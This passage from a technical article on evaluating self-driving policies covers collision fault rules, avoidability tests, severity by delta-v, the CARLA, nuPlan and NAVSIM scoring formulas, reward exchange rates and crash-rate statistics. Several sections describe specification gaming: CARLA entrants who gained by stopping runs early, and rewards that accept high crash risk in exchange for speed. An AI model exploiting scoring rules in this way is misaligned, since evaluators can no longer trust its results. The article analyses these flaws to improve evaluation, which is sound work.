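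The ego vehicle is changing lanes to the left and is halfway into the new lane when a faster car in that lane strikes its rear corner. The other car's centre is 3.4 metres behind the ego vehicle's rear axle and 1.4 metres to the left, or about 158° from the ego vehicle's heading. ReactBench-AD classifies this as a contact from behind and does not count it against the agent, whichever lanes the cars are in. The table in BehaviorBench assigns fault to the ego vehicle because it was changing lanes.

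| Contact | ReactBench-AD | BehaviorBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle creeps into a stopped car | At fault | Not at fault |
| Creeping car touches the ego vehicle's side | Not at fault | At fault |
| Faster car hits the ego vehicle during its lane change | Not at fault | At fault |

The contacts at 0.08 m/s are trivial as crashes, though an evaluation with many queues could contain a lot of them. The lane change matters much more, because cutting in was a recurring error of the Tartu self-play policies. If the policy cuts in and is hit from behind, the collision doesn't count against it under the usual rule, even though an evaluator would want to find that error.

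### Errors the rule excuses and artefacts it keeps

The rule can miss other errors besides cutting in. An ego vehicle that pulls halfway out of a side road and then stops is stationary when a car on the main road hits it, so it counts as not at fault under the first question. So does one that brakes to a halt on a motorway for no reason. A policy trained or selected on at-fault collisions alone could learn that stopping is always safe, which is one reason benchmarks also score progress.

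The rule also misses some artefacts of log replay, because it mainly filters out rear impacts and some side impacts. Suppose the ego vehicle reaches a junction two seconds before the human driver did, and a recorded car turns across its path because the road was clear in the recording. The ego vehicle hits the car with its front edge and is counted as at fault, although a real driver in the other car might well have waited.

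Collisions caused by faulty boxes can also count as at-fault. In NAVSIM, the recorded human drives scored an average of 99.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions before filtering. Dauner and colleagues attribute many of the humans' low overall scores to wrongly placed boxes and to a slightly oversized box for the ego vehicle, which makes it appear to leave the drivable area. They removed scenes where the human driver scored below 80 overall, and the collision score on the filtered training set was 100.

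Finally, even an at-fault count depends on how the surrounding traffic behaves. Distelzweig and colleagues give a run a score of zero for an at-fault collision, for leaving the road or for missing the goal. On their 1,000 most interactive scenarios, a policy trained by self-play scored 59.5 out of 100 when a policy of the same kind drove the other vehicles and 38.8 when those vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The researchers don't report how much of the difference came from collisions, but excusing collisions that weren't the policy's fault did not make the two tests equivalent.

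### Avoidability is a different question

A fault rule looks at the moment of contact. It does not consider whether a better driver would have prevented the collision, and the two verdicts can disagree in either direction:

| | A good driver would have avoided it | No driver could have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| At fault | The ego vehicle runs into a queue that was visible from 100 metres away | A pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s |
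| Not at fault | A neighbouring car drifts slowly into the ego vehicle's lane, and the ego vehicle does not brake | A car runs into the back of the ego vehicle at a red light |

The pedestrian's case follows from the braking distance, v²/(2a) for speed v and deceleration a. Even at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs 6.25 metres to stop.

Theodoridis and colleagues use the same deceleration, a, to identify unavoidable collisions in their test, which places an object where the ego vehicle would arrive after a set time τ. At a constant speed v, the object is vτ away, so braking cannot prevent a collision with a stationary object if v is greater than 2aτ. This limit is 29 km/h (8 m/s) for τ = 0.5 seconds and 58 km/h for τ = 1 second. No vehicle in the test was travelling faster than 40 km/h, which is consistent with their finding that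 unavoidable cases occurred only at 0.5 seconds, where they made up 22% of scenes in one dataset and 28% in the other. The calculation allows no reaction time, so a human driver would have failed to avoid a collision in many more scenes.

### Replaying the crash with another planner

Braking in a straight line is a crude reference, because a driver might also steer round the hazard or slow down earlier. The alternative is to rerun the scenario with a different planner in the ego vehicle. If that planner avoids the collision, the original planner probably has a fixable defect. Nishiyama and colleagues proposed this kind of test in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis in Behaviorally Diverse Simulation* (2020). They searched for collisions at simulated intersections with varied traffic and separated the avoidable from the unavoidable ones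 to find faults specific to the planner under test.

If one planner avoids the crash in such a rerun, the crash was avoidable in that simulation. If ten planners all crash, it may still have been avoidable, because they may share a weakness. The result also depends on when the replacement takes over. A planner that drives from the beginning may go more slowly, arrive after the other car has gone and never face the conflict. One that takes over a second before impact starts with the original planner's speed and position, and may be unable to escape a situation that a better planner would not have entered. Running both versions would help to distinguish a late reaction from a poor approach.

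### Comparison with an attentive human driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its system with a model of a human driver in its Collision Avoidance Testing programme, which it described in 2022. The model represents a non-impaired driver with their eyes on the conflict (NIEON), and predicts when such a driver would begin to respond and what evasive action they would take. This is a higher standard than average human driving, since real drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

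The scenarios are conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent action, such as a car turning across the vehicle's path. Waymo draws them from human crash data, its own test driving and expert knowledge of the area where the service operates. It then simulates them and compares its system with the model on collisions and the risk of serious injury. A crash that someone else started can still count as a failure, but not every crash does.

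In a related Waymo study of a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes, the model avoided 62.5% of the collisions when it drove the vehicle that had to respond, and Waymo's system avoided 75%. They reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and 93%, respectively. The model's failures suggest that even a fully attentive driver could not have avoided over a third of those collisions. But Waymo built the model, chose the scenarios and ran the simulations, so the comparison would be more convincing if an outside group repeated it.

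### Generating crashes that a careful driver would avoid

Avoidability matters especially when a program creates the crashes. An adversarial scenario generator steers another vehicle to make the ego vehicle collide, and the simplest way is to ram it. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that testers learn little about the system under test from such crashes. Their method, CARS, is designed to generate crashes that a careful and competent driver would have avoided. This standard comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

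CARS scores the surrounding vehicles at every timestep by the threat they pose, and the highest-scoring one acts as the adversary. It switches to another vehicle only after that vehicle has scored highest for five steps in a row, which happens in 12% to 16% of runs. A generative model trained on traffic data proposes the adversary's movements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that the adversary closes in on the ego vehicle and collides with it.

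To attribute a crash, Xiao and colleagues keep the adversary's path fixed and replace the ego vehicle's response with that of a reference driver. Let C be 1 if a run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The crash is attributable to the agent if:

C(agent) = 1 and C(reference) = 0

The main reference is the Fuzzy Safety Model, or FSM. It follows the path that the ego vehicle took and controls only the speed. Two risk values, each between 0 and 1, determine how hard it brakes. PFS rises when the vehicle could not stop if the adversary braked hard, and CFS rises when a collision is imminent. With a comfortable deceleration b_c and a maximum b_m, the commanded deceleration is:

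b = b_c + CFS · (b_m − b_c) if CFS > 0, and b = PFS · b_c otherwise

If b_c were 3 m/s² and b_m 7 m/s², a CFS of 0.5 would give braking of 5 m/s². The model then adds a reaction delay and a limit on how quickly braking can build up. Xiao and colleagues repeat the check with a Japanese model of a careful driver and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances.

They compared CARS with three other generators on nuScenes. The first three numeric columns give the share of generated collisions that each reference avoided, and the last gives the average share of timesteps in which the adversary's motion was physically implausible.

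| Generator | FSM | Japanese model | RSS | Implausible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

In the CARS collisions, all three references avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases, and none did in 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, whether the collision counts against the agent depends on which careful driver the evaluator chooses as the reference. Attribution under FSM stayed high when Xiao and colleagues changed the planner under test, at 86.0% and 87.8%, but fell to 76.4% on Chinese motorways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. They say the roundabout figure is low partly because the references can brake but not steer.

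These percentages describe the generated crashes, not the planner's safety, because the denominator includes only collisions that the generator produced. The adversary's reward, as Xiao and colleagues list it, has terms for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle but none for avoidability, and the reference check comes afterwards. The share of avoidable crashes is probably high because the adversary's approaches are sustained and plausible, which gives a careful driver time to brake.

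The adversary's path is fixed, so, as in log replay, the adversary does not respond to the reference driver's braking. The reference driver also reuses the ego vehicle's path, so if the agent's mistake was to steer into a dangerous position, the reference driver has to make the same mistake and can only brake. The method covers only one adversary at a time and does not cover pedestrians or cyclists.

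### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, objects to counting crashes by fault. A passenger with a neck injury is hurt just as badly when the other driver was following too closely. If a fleet gets hit from behind unusually often, perhaps because its cars brake unexpectedly, a count of at-fault crashes would hide a risk that the fleet creates. The companies that operate the vehicles also should not be the ones to assign blame, because they have an obvious interest in the outcome.

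The usual reply is that a simulator's fault rule separates a policy's errors from artefacts of the test and has nothing to do with legal blame. One such artefact is a recorded car that drives through the ego vehicle because it cannot brake. This reply seems right for log replay. The replayed car in the first example put nobody at risk, and training a policy never to slow down in front of such a car would make the policy worse.

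The reply doesn't apply to real roads, where the driver behind could have braked but didn't. The impact is part of what happens when this vehicle drives in this traffic. Road crash reports should therefore count every crash and list any judgement of fault as an additional detail, made by someone other than the operator. Simulated traffic that reacts to the agent is an intermediate case, and how far to trust a finding that the agent was not at fault depends on how realistically the other drivers behave.

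### What reporting both counts preserves

An evaluator can report both the total collisions and the at-fault ones. *V-Max* records one flag for any overlap during a scenario and a separate flag for an at-fault collision under nuPlan's criteria. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, since a program has to find every contact anyway to determine which were at-fault collisions.

The two counts can even rank policies differently. The figures that Cornelisse and colleagues give for two policies in replayed human traffic are an example, assuming that both counts cover the same scenarios:

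| Policy | All collisions | At fault | Not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 4.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Plain self-play | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The self-play policy looks much safer when all collisions are counted, but the imitation-trained policy is slightly ahead on at-fault collisions. Its 2.8% rate of blameless collisions could come from replayed cars that failed to react to reasonable driving, or from a habit of stopping and braking in awkward places that the rule excuses. These explanations call for different fixes, but readers of a paper that reported only the 1.6% at-fault rate wouldn't know about the blameless collisions.

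To tell whether the blameless collisions are artefacts of the simulated traffic or results of the policy's driving, the evaluator needs to break them down by type and preferably rerun the same scenarios with reactive traffic. If the rear impacts disappear when the following cars can brake, they were mostly artefacts, but if many remain, the policy's driving is the more likely cause. For the breakdown, the evaluator should store the speeds of both road users at first touch, the position of the contact, the type of road user and the lanes that the ego vehicle occupied. Others can then apply a different rule, such as a speed threshold of 0.1 m/s instead of 0.05 m/s or counting every contact with a cyclist, without running the test again.

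## Grading severity and combining failures into one score

A collision count gives a scrape at walking pace the same weight as a crash at motorway speed. Two measures that can distinguish them are contact speed, which is the ego vehicle's speed at the moment of contact, and delta-v, which is the change in a vehicle's velocity caused by an impact. These measures can differ greatly. If an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s touches the back of a car travelling at 29 m/s, its contact speed is 30 m/s but its delta-v is only about 0.5 m/s.

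### Calculating delta-v

Suppose the ego vehicle, with mass m₁ and speed v₁, runs into the back of a slower vehicle with mass m₂ and speed v₂. The impact is so short that braking and tyre forces barely matter, so the total momentum stays the same. If the two vehicles lock together, they move off at a common speed:

v = (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Subtracting this from v₁ gives the speed that the ego vehicle loses, which is m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) times the closing speed, v₁ − v₂. Real vehicles bounce apart slightly. The coefficient of restitution, e, is the speed at which they separate divided by the speed at which they met. Including it gives:

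Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · (1 + e) · (v₁ − v₂)

Cornelisse and colleagues use this formula with e = 0.1. If the ego vehicle weighs 1,500 kg and hits a 2,500 kg van at a closing speed of 10 m/s, its delta-v is 0.625 × 1.1 × 10 = 6.9 m/s. The van's delta-v is 4.1 m/s, so the people in the lighter vehicle are jolted harder, regardless of which driver made the mistake.

This becomes a problem when a car hits a pedestrian. Cornelisse and colleagues give pedestrians a mass of 75 kg and record only the ego vehicle's delta-v. A 1,500 kg car that hits a standing pedestrian at 10 m/s has a delta-v of 0.5 m/s, while the pedestrian's is 10.5 m/s. At 30 km/h, the car's delta-v is below Waymo's reporting threshold of 1 mph (0.45 m/s). An evaluator should therefore use the larger of the two delta-vs, or report contact speed for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

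### From delta-v to injuries

An injury-risk curve gives the probability that an occupant suffers an injury of a stated severity at a given delta-v. Researchers fit such curves to records of real crashes, often with a logistic function, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off near 1. With invented coefficients, a curve for serious injury might be:

P(injury) = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 0.4·Δv))

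This gives a risk of 1.5% at 2 m/s, 10% at 7 m/s and 45% at 12 m/s. Adding up the risks over all crashes gives the expected number of injuries, assuming one occupant per vehicle.

The curve's shape makes average delta-v a poor summary. Two crashes at 7 m/s have the same average as one at 2 m/s and one at 12 m/s, but on this curve the first pair leads to 0.20 expected injuries and the second to 0.47. The most severe crashes contribute most of the harm, so an evaluator should at least report the share of crashes above a high delta-v threshold.

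### What severity added in the self-play study

The two self-play policies of Cornelisse and colleagues differed only in the penalty that kept one of them close to a policy imitating human drivers. Both trained for 20 billion timesteps, about 63 years of driving, with the same reward and settings. The penalty is the second term of the training objective:

L = L(self-play) + λ · D(imitation policy ‖ driving policy)

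D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they diverge. The weight λ was 0.075. The researchers then tested both policies in 10,000 new scenarios with replayed human traffic:

| Measure | Plain self-play | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Runs with an at-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% |
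| Runs in which the vehicle left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Runs that reached the goal without either failure | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Average delta-v of at-fault collisions | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
| Highest delta-v | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| At-fault collisions above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 23.3% | 2.0% |

The success rate hardly changed, because the policy with human data collided less but left the road more often. Severity fell much further than the at-fault rate, but only at high delta-v. Below about 5 m/s, the two distributions of delta-v were nearly identical.

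The severity figures are inconsistent, however. Cornelisse and colleagues list 213 at-fault collisions for plain self-play and 62 for the other policy, but the published shares don't correspond to whole numbers of collisions out of either total. The shares would fit totals of 86 and 51. For plain self-play, the shares also imply an average delta-v of at least 2.56 m/s, above the published 2.10. Under either set of totals, collisions above 15 mph fell from at least 20 to about one. The improvement is probably real, but with only about one such collision left, we can't tell how large it is.

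Speed is the likely explanation. Plain self-play finished its runs in 38 timesteps on average, compared with 64 for the policy with human data. In videos, it drove very fast and swerved around the replayed cars. Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the policy with human data kept longer following distances and yielded at intersections.

The test also affects delta-v because a replayed car never brakes before an impact, which makes some closing speeds higher than they would be with a human driver. The severity figures leave out collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault.

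### CARLA's driving score

Benchmarks usually combine collisions with other failures into one number. CARLA's leaderboard calculates a driving score for each route by multiplying route completion, the percentage of the route that the agent covered, by an infraction penalty between 0 and 1. It then averages the scores over all routes.

The formula for P has changed. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* assign each type of infraction a factor p and multiply the factors together, once for every infraction. Two collisions with vehicles leave 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the score. Version 2.0 kept the earlier factors and added penalties for failing to yield to emergency vehicles, for running out of time in a blocked scenario and for driving too slowly. The current version, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*,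 adds up coefficients c instead:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c · number of infractions)

| Infraction | Factor p in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 | Share of the score left after one in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Red light, failure to yield or scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
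| Stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Distance driven off the road does not count towards the score. Neither version accounts for how hard an impact was, so hitting a pedestrian at 1 m/s carries the same penalty as hitting one at 15 m/s.

One infraction costs nearly the same in both versions, but repeated infractions cost much less in the new one. CARLA made the change in March 2025 because participants had discovered that they could score higher by ending a run early than by trying to finish the route. An agent that hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route shows why:

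| Route completed | Vehicles hit | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

This agent scored highest under the old formula by stopping at 40%, but it now gains by continuing. The same complete drive also scores almost three times as high under the new formula, which is why CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

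An agent can still gain by stopping early under the new formula if infractions are spread unevenly along a route, although the CARLA team expects the formula to make early stopping pointless. Suppose an agent has covered 90% of a route without an infraction and can see a difficult junction ahead. It scores 90 if it stops, 100 if it finishes cleanly, and 58.8 if it hits a vehicle and then finishes. Stopping gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of a collision is above 24%. The threshold under the old formula was 25%, so the incentive is almost the same as before.

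### An equal score for a stuck agent and a crash

Suppose a cautious agent keeps up with traffic for half of a route, stops behind a parked lorry and never moves again. CARLA ends the run after 180 seconds without action. The agent has no infractions, so its score is 50 × 1 = 50. A fast agent finishes the same route but hits a pedestrian, so its score is 100 × 0.5 = 50. The two agents tie under all three versions of the leaderboard. If the fast agent had hit a car instead of a pedestrian, it would have scored higher than the cautious one.

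An agent that drives very slowly can score even lower than the one that hit the pedestrian. In version 2.1, the penalty for driving too slowly adds as much as 0.4 to the sum each time the agent completes a quarter of the route. An agent that finishes without hitting anything but gets the full penalty all four times would score 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 38.5.

Agents get stuck often enough for this to matter. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, report that policies trained by reinforcement learning often stalled in CARLA, spending up to 70% of an episode immobile. The tie follows from CARLA's coefficients, which treat one pedestrian collision as equivalent to missing half a route. Any score that combines crashes with progress has to set how much lost progress equals a crash.

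The components of the score also overlap. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) found that many blocked agents and scenario timeouts in CARLA resulted directly from an earlier collision. A crash therefore lowers P, and it also lowers R if it leaves the vehicle stuck. Whether the vehicle gets stuck may depend more on where the vehicles came to rest than on how serious the crash was.

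A reader also cannot calculate the overall driving score from average route completion and the average infraction score. The driving score is calculated by multiplying the two for each route and then averaging the results, which generally gives a different number from multiplying the two averages, as explained in CARLA's documentation. Koran and colleagues gave an existing agent, TransFuser++, a module that estimates collision risk from video. Compared with the original agent, average route completion rose by 6.62% and the average infraction score by 19.23%. Multiplying these gains suggests a 27% higher driving score, but the actual gain was 14.12%.

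### The nuPlan and NAVSIM scores

nuPlan and NAVSIM treat collisions as a veto instead of a deduction. In both, some terms multiply the score and the others enter a weighted average. nuPlan first scores each scenario, then each type of scenario and finally the planner as a whole. Its closed-loop score for one scenario is:

NC · DAC · DDC · MP · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 4·SL + 2·C) / 16

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, DDC for driving in the right direction and MP for making at least some progress. An at-fault collision with another road user sets NC to 0, which makes the whole score 0. A collision with a fixed object such as a traffic cone sets NC to ½. Inside the brackets, TTC is 1 if time to collision stayed above a limit, EP is progress as a share of the human driver's, SL is compliance with the speed limit and C is comfort.

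NAVSIM's original score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), drops the direction, minimum-progress and speed-limit terms:

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

An extended version, EPDMS, restores driving direction as a multiplier and adds traffic light compliance as another. Autoware Foundation lists the weighted terms in EPDMS as progress and time to collision, with a weight of 5 each, and lane keeping and two kinds of comfort, with a weight of 2 each. EPDMS also has a human filter, which cancels a penalty when the human driver in the recording committed the same violation. This removes many false penalties caused by badly placed boxes. However, it could also cancel the penalty for a planner that crossed into the oncoming lane for no reason in a scene where the human did so to pass an obstacle.

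A veto prevents progress from making up for a crash within one scene, but a benchmark averages over many scenes, so progress in some can offset crashes in others. Suppose an agent never moves, although the road ahead is clear. Its progress is 0 and every other term is 1, so its PDMS is (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.583 in every scene. A fast agent that scores 0 in scenes where it crashes and 1 in all others gets the same average if it crashes in 41.7% of scenes.

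| Score | Timid agent | Its score out of 100 | Share of scenes with a crash at which a fast agent ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | Never moves | 58.3 | 41.7% |
| EPDMS | Never moves | 68.8 | 31.3% |
| nuPlan | Covers just over a fifth of the human's distance | 75.0 | 25.0% |

The extended NAVSIM score gives the motionless agent a higher score than the original does because it adds terms that a parked car satisfies. These terms reduce the weight of progress from 5/12 of the weighted average to 5/16. nuPlan would give the same agent 0 because its minimum-progress term requires about a fifth of the human driver's progress. But an agent that barely meets this requirement gets 75 points, so nuPlan scores stuck and slow agents very differently.

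### The crash risk that a reward accepts

Reinforcement learning rewards also set exchange rates, and a policy will exploit them over billions of timesteps. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for reward functions. They applied the checks to published work on driving and found flaws in nearly all of it. They consider the checks useful for performance metrics as well.

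One check looks for the crash risk at which a reward makes driving and staying put equally attractive. It compares three runs: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash and one in which the vehicle stands still. If their total rewards are S, K and I, the vehicle should be indifferent between standing still and driving with a crash probability p when:

p·K + (1 − p)·S = I, so p = (S − I) / (S − K)

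The reward favours driving whenever the crash risk is below p. The evaluator can convert p into a distance between crashes and compare it with that of human drivers. If the reward favours driving at a crash rate no human driver would tolerate, its crash penalty is too small relative to its reward for driving, even if a policy trained on it drives well.

Cornelisse and colleagues use a reward with S = 1, K = −1 and I = 0, which puts the indifference point at p = 0.5. Under this reward, a policy that crashed in just under half of its nine-second runs would still score higher on average than one that stood still.

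A policy seldom faces a choice that stark, but it constantly chooses how fast to drive. Cornelisse and colleagues discount future rewards by 1% per timestep, so arriving after 64 timesteps is worth 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.526 and arriving after 38 is worth 0.683. These are the average run lengths of their two policies. Suppose the slower drive is perfectly safe and any crash on the faster one happens halfway, at a cost of 0.826. The faster drive is still the better choice as long as:

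0.683·(1 − p) − 0.826·p > 0.526

The reward therefore favored saving 2.6 seconds whenever the chance of a crash was below about 10%. Agents trained by plain self-play crashed far less often than that, presumably because they could usually drive fast without hitting anything. But the reward gave them little incentive to slow down for a small risk, and none to prefer a gentle crash to a violent one.

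Adding terms does not necessarily solve the problem. The highway agent of Rachum and colleagues learned to accept more crashes to earn a speed bonus. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort the terms of published driving rewards into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, and identify the way researchers combine them as one of the main limitations. Every added term needs a weight, which changes how much crash risk the agent will accept to earn reward from the other terms.

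### One score or separate counts

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a single number to compare two runs, and a leaderboard needs one to rank its entries. A fixed formula also stops researchers from choosing whichever measure makes their system look best, and it prevents an agent from winning on collisions alone by refusing to move. One of the Tartu self-play policies, for instance, nearly matched Gigaflow on collisions but had a much lower driving score.

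A score becomes less reliable as evidence once researchers use it to select models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Sequence of Expert* that nuPlan's online test is no longer available, so researchers often use the same set of scenarios, Val14, both to choose their best model and to report its final result. Part of that model's score may come from luck on those scenarios, or from driving behavior that suits the scoring formula.

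A single total can also hide who gets hurt. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical United States where every car is autonomous and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but the remaining deaths are all of one kind. The essay argues that lower net harm is a minimum requirement and that the public would still object to this concentration of risk. A driving score has the same weakness, since ten collisions with cyclists and ten with parked cars can produce similar averages.

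Publishing the separate counts next to the score takes very little effort and lets readers apply their own weights. If one agent has the lowest count for every type of failure, any sensible set of weights will rank it first. If the ranking depends on the weights, the evaluator should say so and show at which weights it changes.

The ranking could flip for the two policies tested by Cornelisse and colleagues. The policy that used human data had fewer and milder collisions but left the road more than twice as often. Choosing between them would require knowing whether the car only put a wheel over the kerb or ended up in a ditch, and the study graded severity only for collisions.

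## Computing a collision rate and its uncertainty

A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the amount of driving, which can be measured as distance, time, or the number of scenarios, episodes or agents. The choice of measure can change which of two policies looks safer.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose two policies each attempt 1,000 routes of one kilometre, and a collision does not end the run. One is cautious and often stops behind an obstacle until time runs out. The other is fast and finishes every route, but collides twice as often.

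| | Cautious policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10 | 20 |
| Distance and time driven | 400 km in 50 hours | 1,000 km in 25 hours |
| Collisions per 100 routes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Collisions per hour | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Collisions per 100 km | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The cautious policy has fewer collisions per route and per hour, but the fast one has fewer per kilometre. Distance is usually the best denominator for a vehicle that has to take people somewhere, because a car accumulates no distance while standing still.

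Scenarios and episodes also give different percentages, because an evaluator may run the same scenario several times. If a policy drives 100 scenarios three times each and crashes once in 30 of them, it has crashed in 10% of episodes but 30% of scenarios. Both percentages also depend on how long the episodes last. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, plain self-play collided in 2.7% of episodes and the policy trained with human data in 2.0%, so self-play's collision rate per episode was 35% higher. But its episodes lasted 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the other policy, so its collision rate per second of driving was about 2.3 times as high.

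When one policy drives every vehicle, a collision count may be the number of crashes or the number of vehicles involved. If two of 32 vehicles collide in every episode, the collision rate is 100% when measured by episode and 6.25% when measured by vehicle.

The risk of a crash per mile depends on the type of road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission for regulatory approval in Europe, gives mileage by type of road for FSD (Supervised), a system that steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. In North America in 2025, highways made up 63% of the miles driven with the system and 46% of the miles that people drove themselves in Teslas with active safety features. If both kinds of driving led to one crash per million miles on highways and four on other roads (invented rates), FSD would average 2.1 crashes per million miles and manual driving 2.6. FSD's rate would be 20% lower only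 because more of its miles were on highways. Even if FSD's crash rate were 10% higher than manual driving's on every type of road, its overall rate would still be about 11% lower.

Tesla avoids this error by comparing rates within each class of road. It acknowledges that it does not control for congestion, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy, which would explain part of any difference in rates.

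### What US crash reports contain

In the United States, companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply if the vehicle's driving automation system was engaged, or an attempt to engage it failed, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

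The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which can do the whole driving task under at least some conditions, from Level 2 systems such as FSD (Supervised), which need constant supervision.

| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, an airbag deployment or a vehicle towed away | The same list without tow-aways |
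| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000, and some with less | No report |

Operators of automated driving systems must report a crash with less than $1,000 of damage only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, they must report a robotaxi bumping the car in front, but may not have to report another car bumping the robotaxi from behind. Before June 2025, they had to report any physical contact, so a fall in the number of reports since then does not show that the vehicles drive better.

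The order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, counts nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, roughly 85% of all reports for driver-assistance systems. It also believes that Tesla's systems cover more miles than any competitor's, so the high count could reflect heavier use, higher risk, or both.

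Tesla uses a much shorter window in its own statistics. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, reports that the company records a crash under FSD if the system was active within five seconds of it. Tesla says this is because drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take over. Suppose the car chooses a closing lane, and the driver takes over eight seconds before impact but fails to merge. That crash falls within NHTSA's window but outside Tesla's. If Tesla then records it as manual driving, it also raises the manual crash rate with which FSD is compared.

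A longer window has the opposite problem, because it includes crashes that happened after the driver had been in full control for some time. An evaluator could report the rate for several windows, as long as they use the same rule to assign crashes to manual driving.

### What the vehicle itself records

Most cars have an event data recorder, which stores readings such as speed, braking and throttle position from the moments before a crash. Federal rules specify what a recorder must store but do not require manufacturers to fit one. The original rule, from 2006, requires five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. Later research for NHTSA found that five seconds was often too short to capture critical manoeuvres at intersections or before a car left the road.

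NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the period to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or 200 readings instead of ten. Manufacturers objected that this needed more memory and larger reserves of backup power. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) therefore gives them more time. A quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Manufacturers that make few vehicles have until 2032.

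Even the new recorders will store less than the 30 seconds specified in the crash-reporting order. They also save data only when an impact exceeds a threshold or a device such as an airbag deploys. A collision with a pedestrian barely slows a car, so it may leave no record. Investigators of automated vehicle crashes depend heavily on the operator's logs.

### What nine crashes can establish

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, or about one per 56,000 miles, according to early reports from when the cars still carried a human supervisor. The figure is out of date, but it illustrates how uncertain a rate is when it is based on so few crashes.

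The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of crashes is μ, the probability of exactly k crashes is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

An exact 95% interval contains every value of μ that fits the observed count reasonably well. The upper end, 17.09, is the μ at which nine or fewer crashes would have a 2.5% probability. The lower end, 4.12, is the μ at which nine or more would have a 2.5% probability. Dividing 500,000 miles by each gives a range from one crash per 29,000 miles to one per 121,000, so the true rate could be less than half the observed rate or nearly twice as high.

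A common shortcut, k ± 1.96·√k, gives 3.1 to 14.9 crashes for k = 9, and both limits are too low. The shortcut works better for large counts. The margin shrinks slowly as the count grows, from about ±20% with 100 crashes to about ±10% with 400.

The same calculation applies to simulated runs when crashes are rare. For the policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained with human data, about 70 at-fault collisions give an interval from 55 to 88 collisions, or 0.55% to 0.88% of scenarios. The 2.1% rate for plain self-play is far above this interval.

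The Poisson model assumes that crashes are independent and that the underlying rate stays the same. Neither assumption holds exactly for a robotaxi fleet. A single software fault can cause several similar crashes in a week, and an update that fixes the fault changes the rate. The interval is therefore likely to be too narrow, and it doesn't account for uncertainty about which events to count.

### The rule of three

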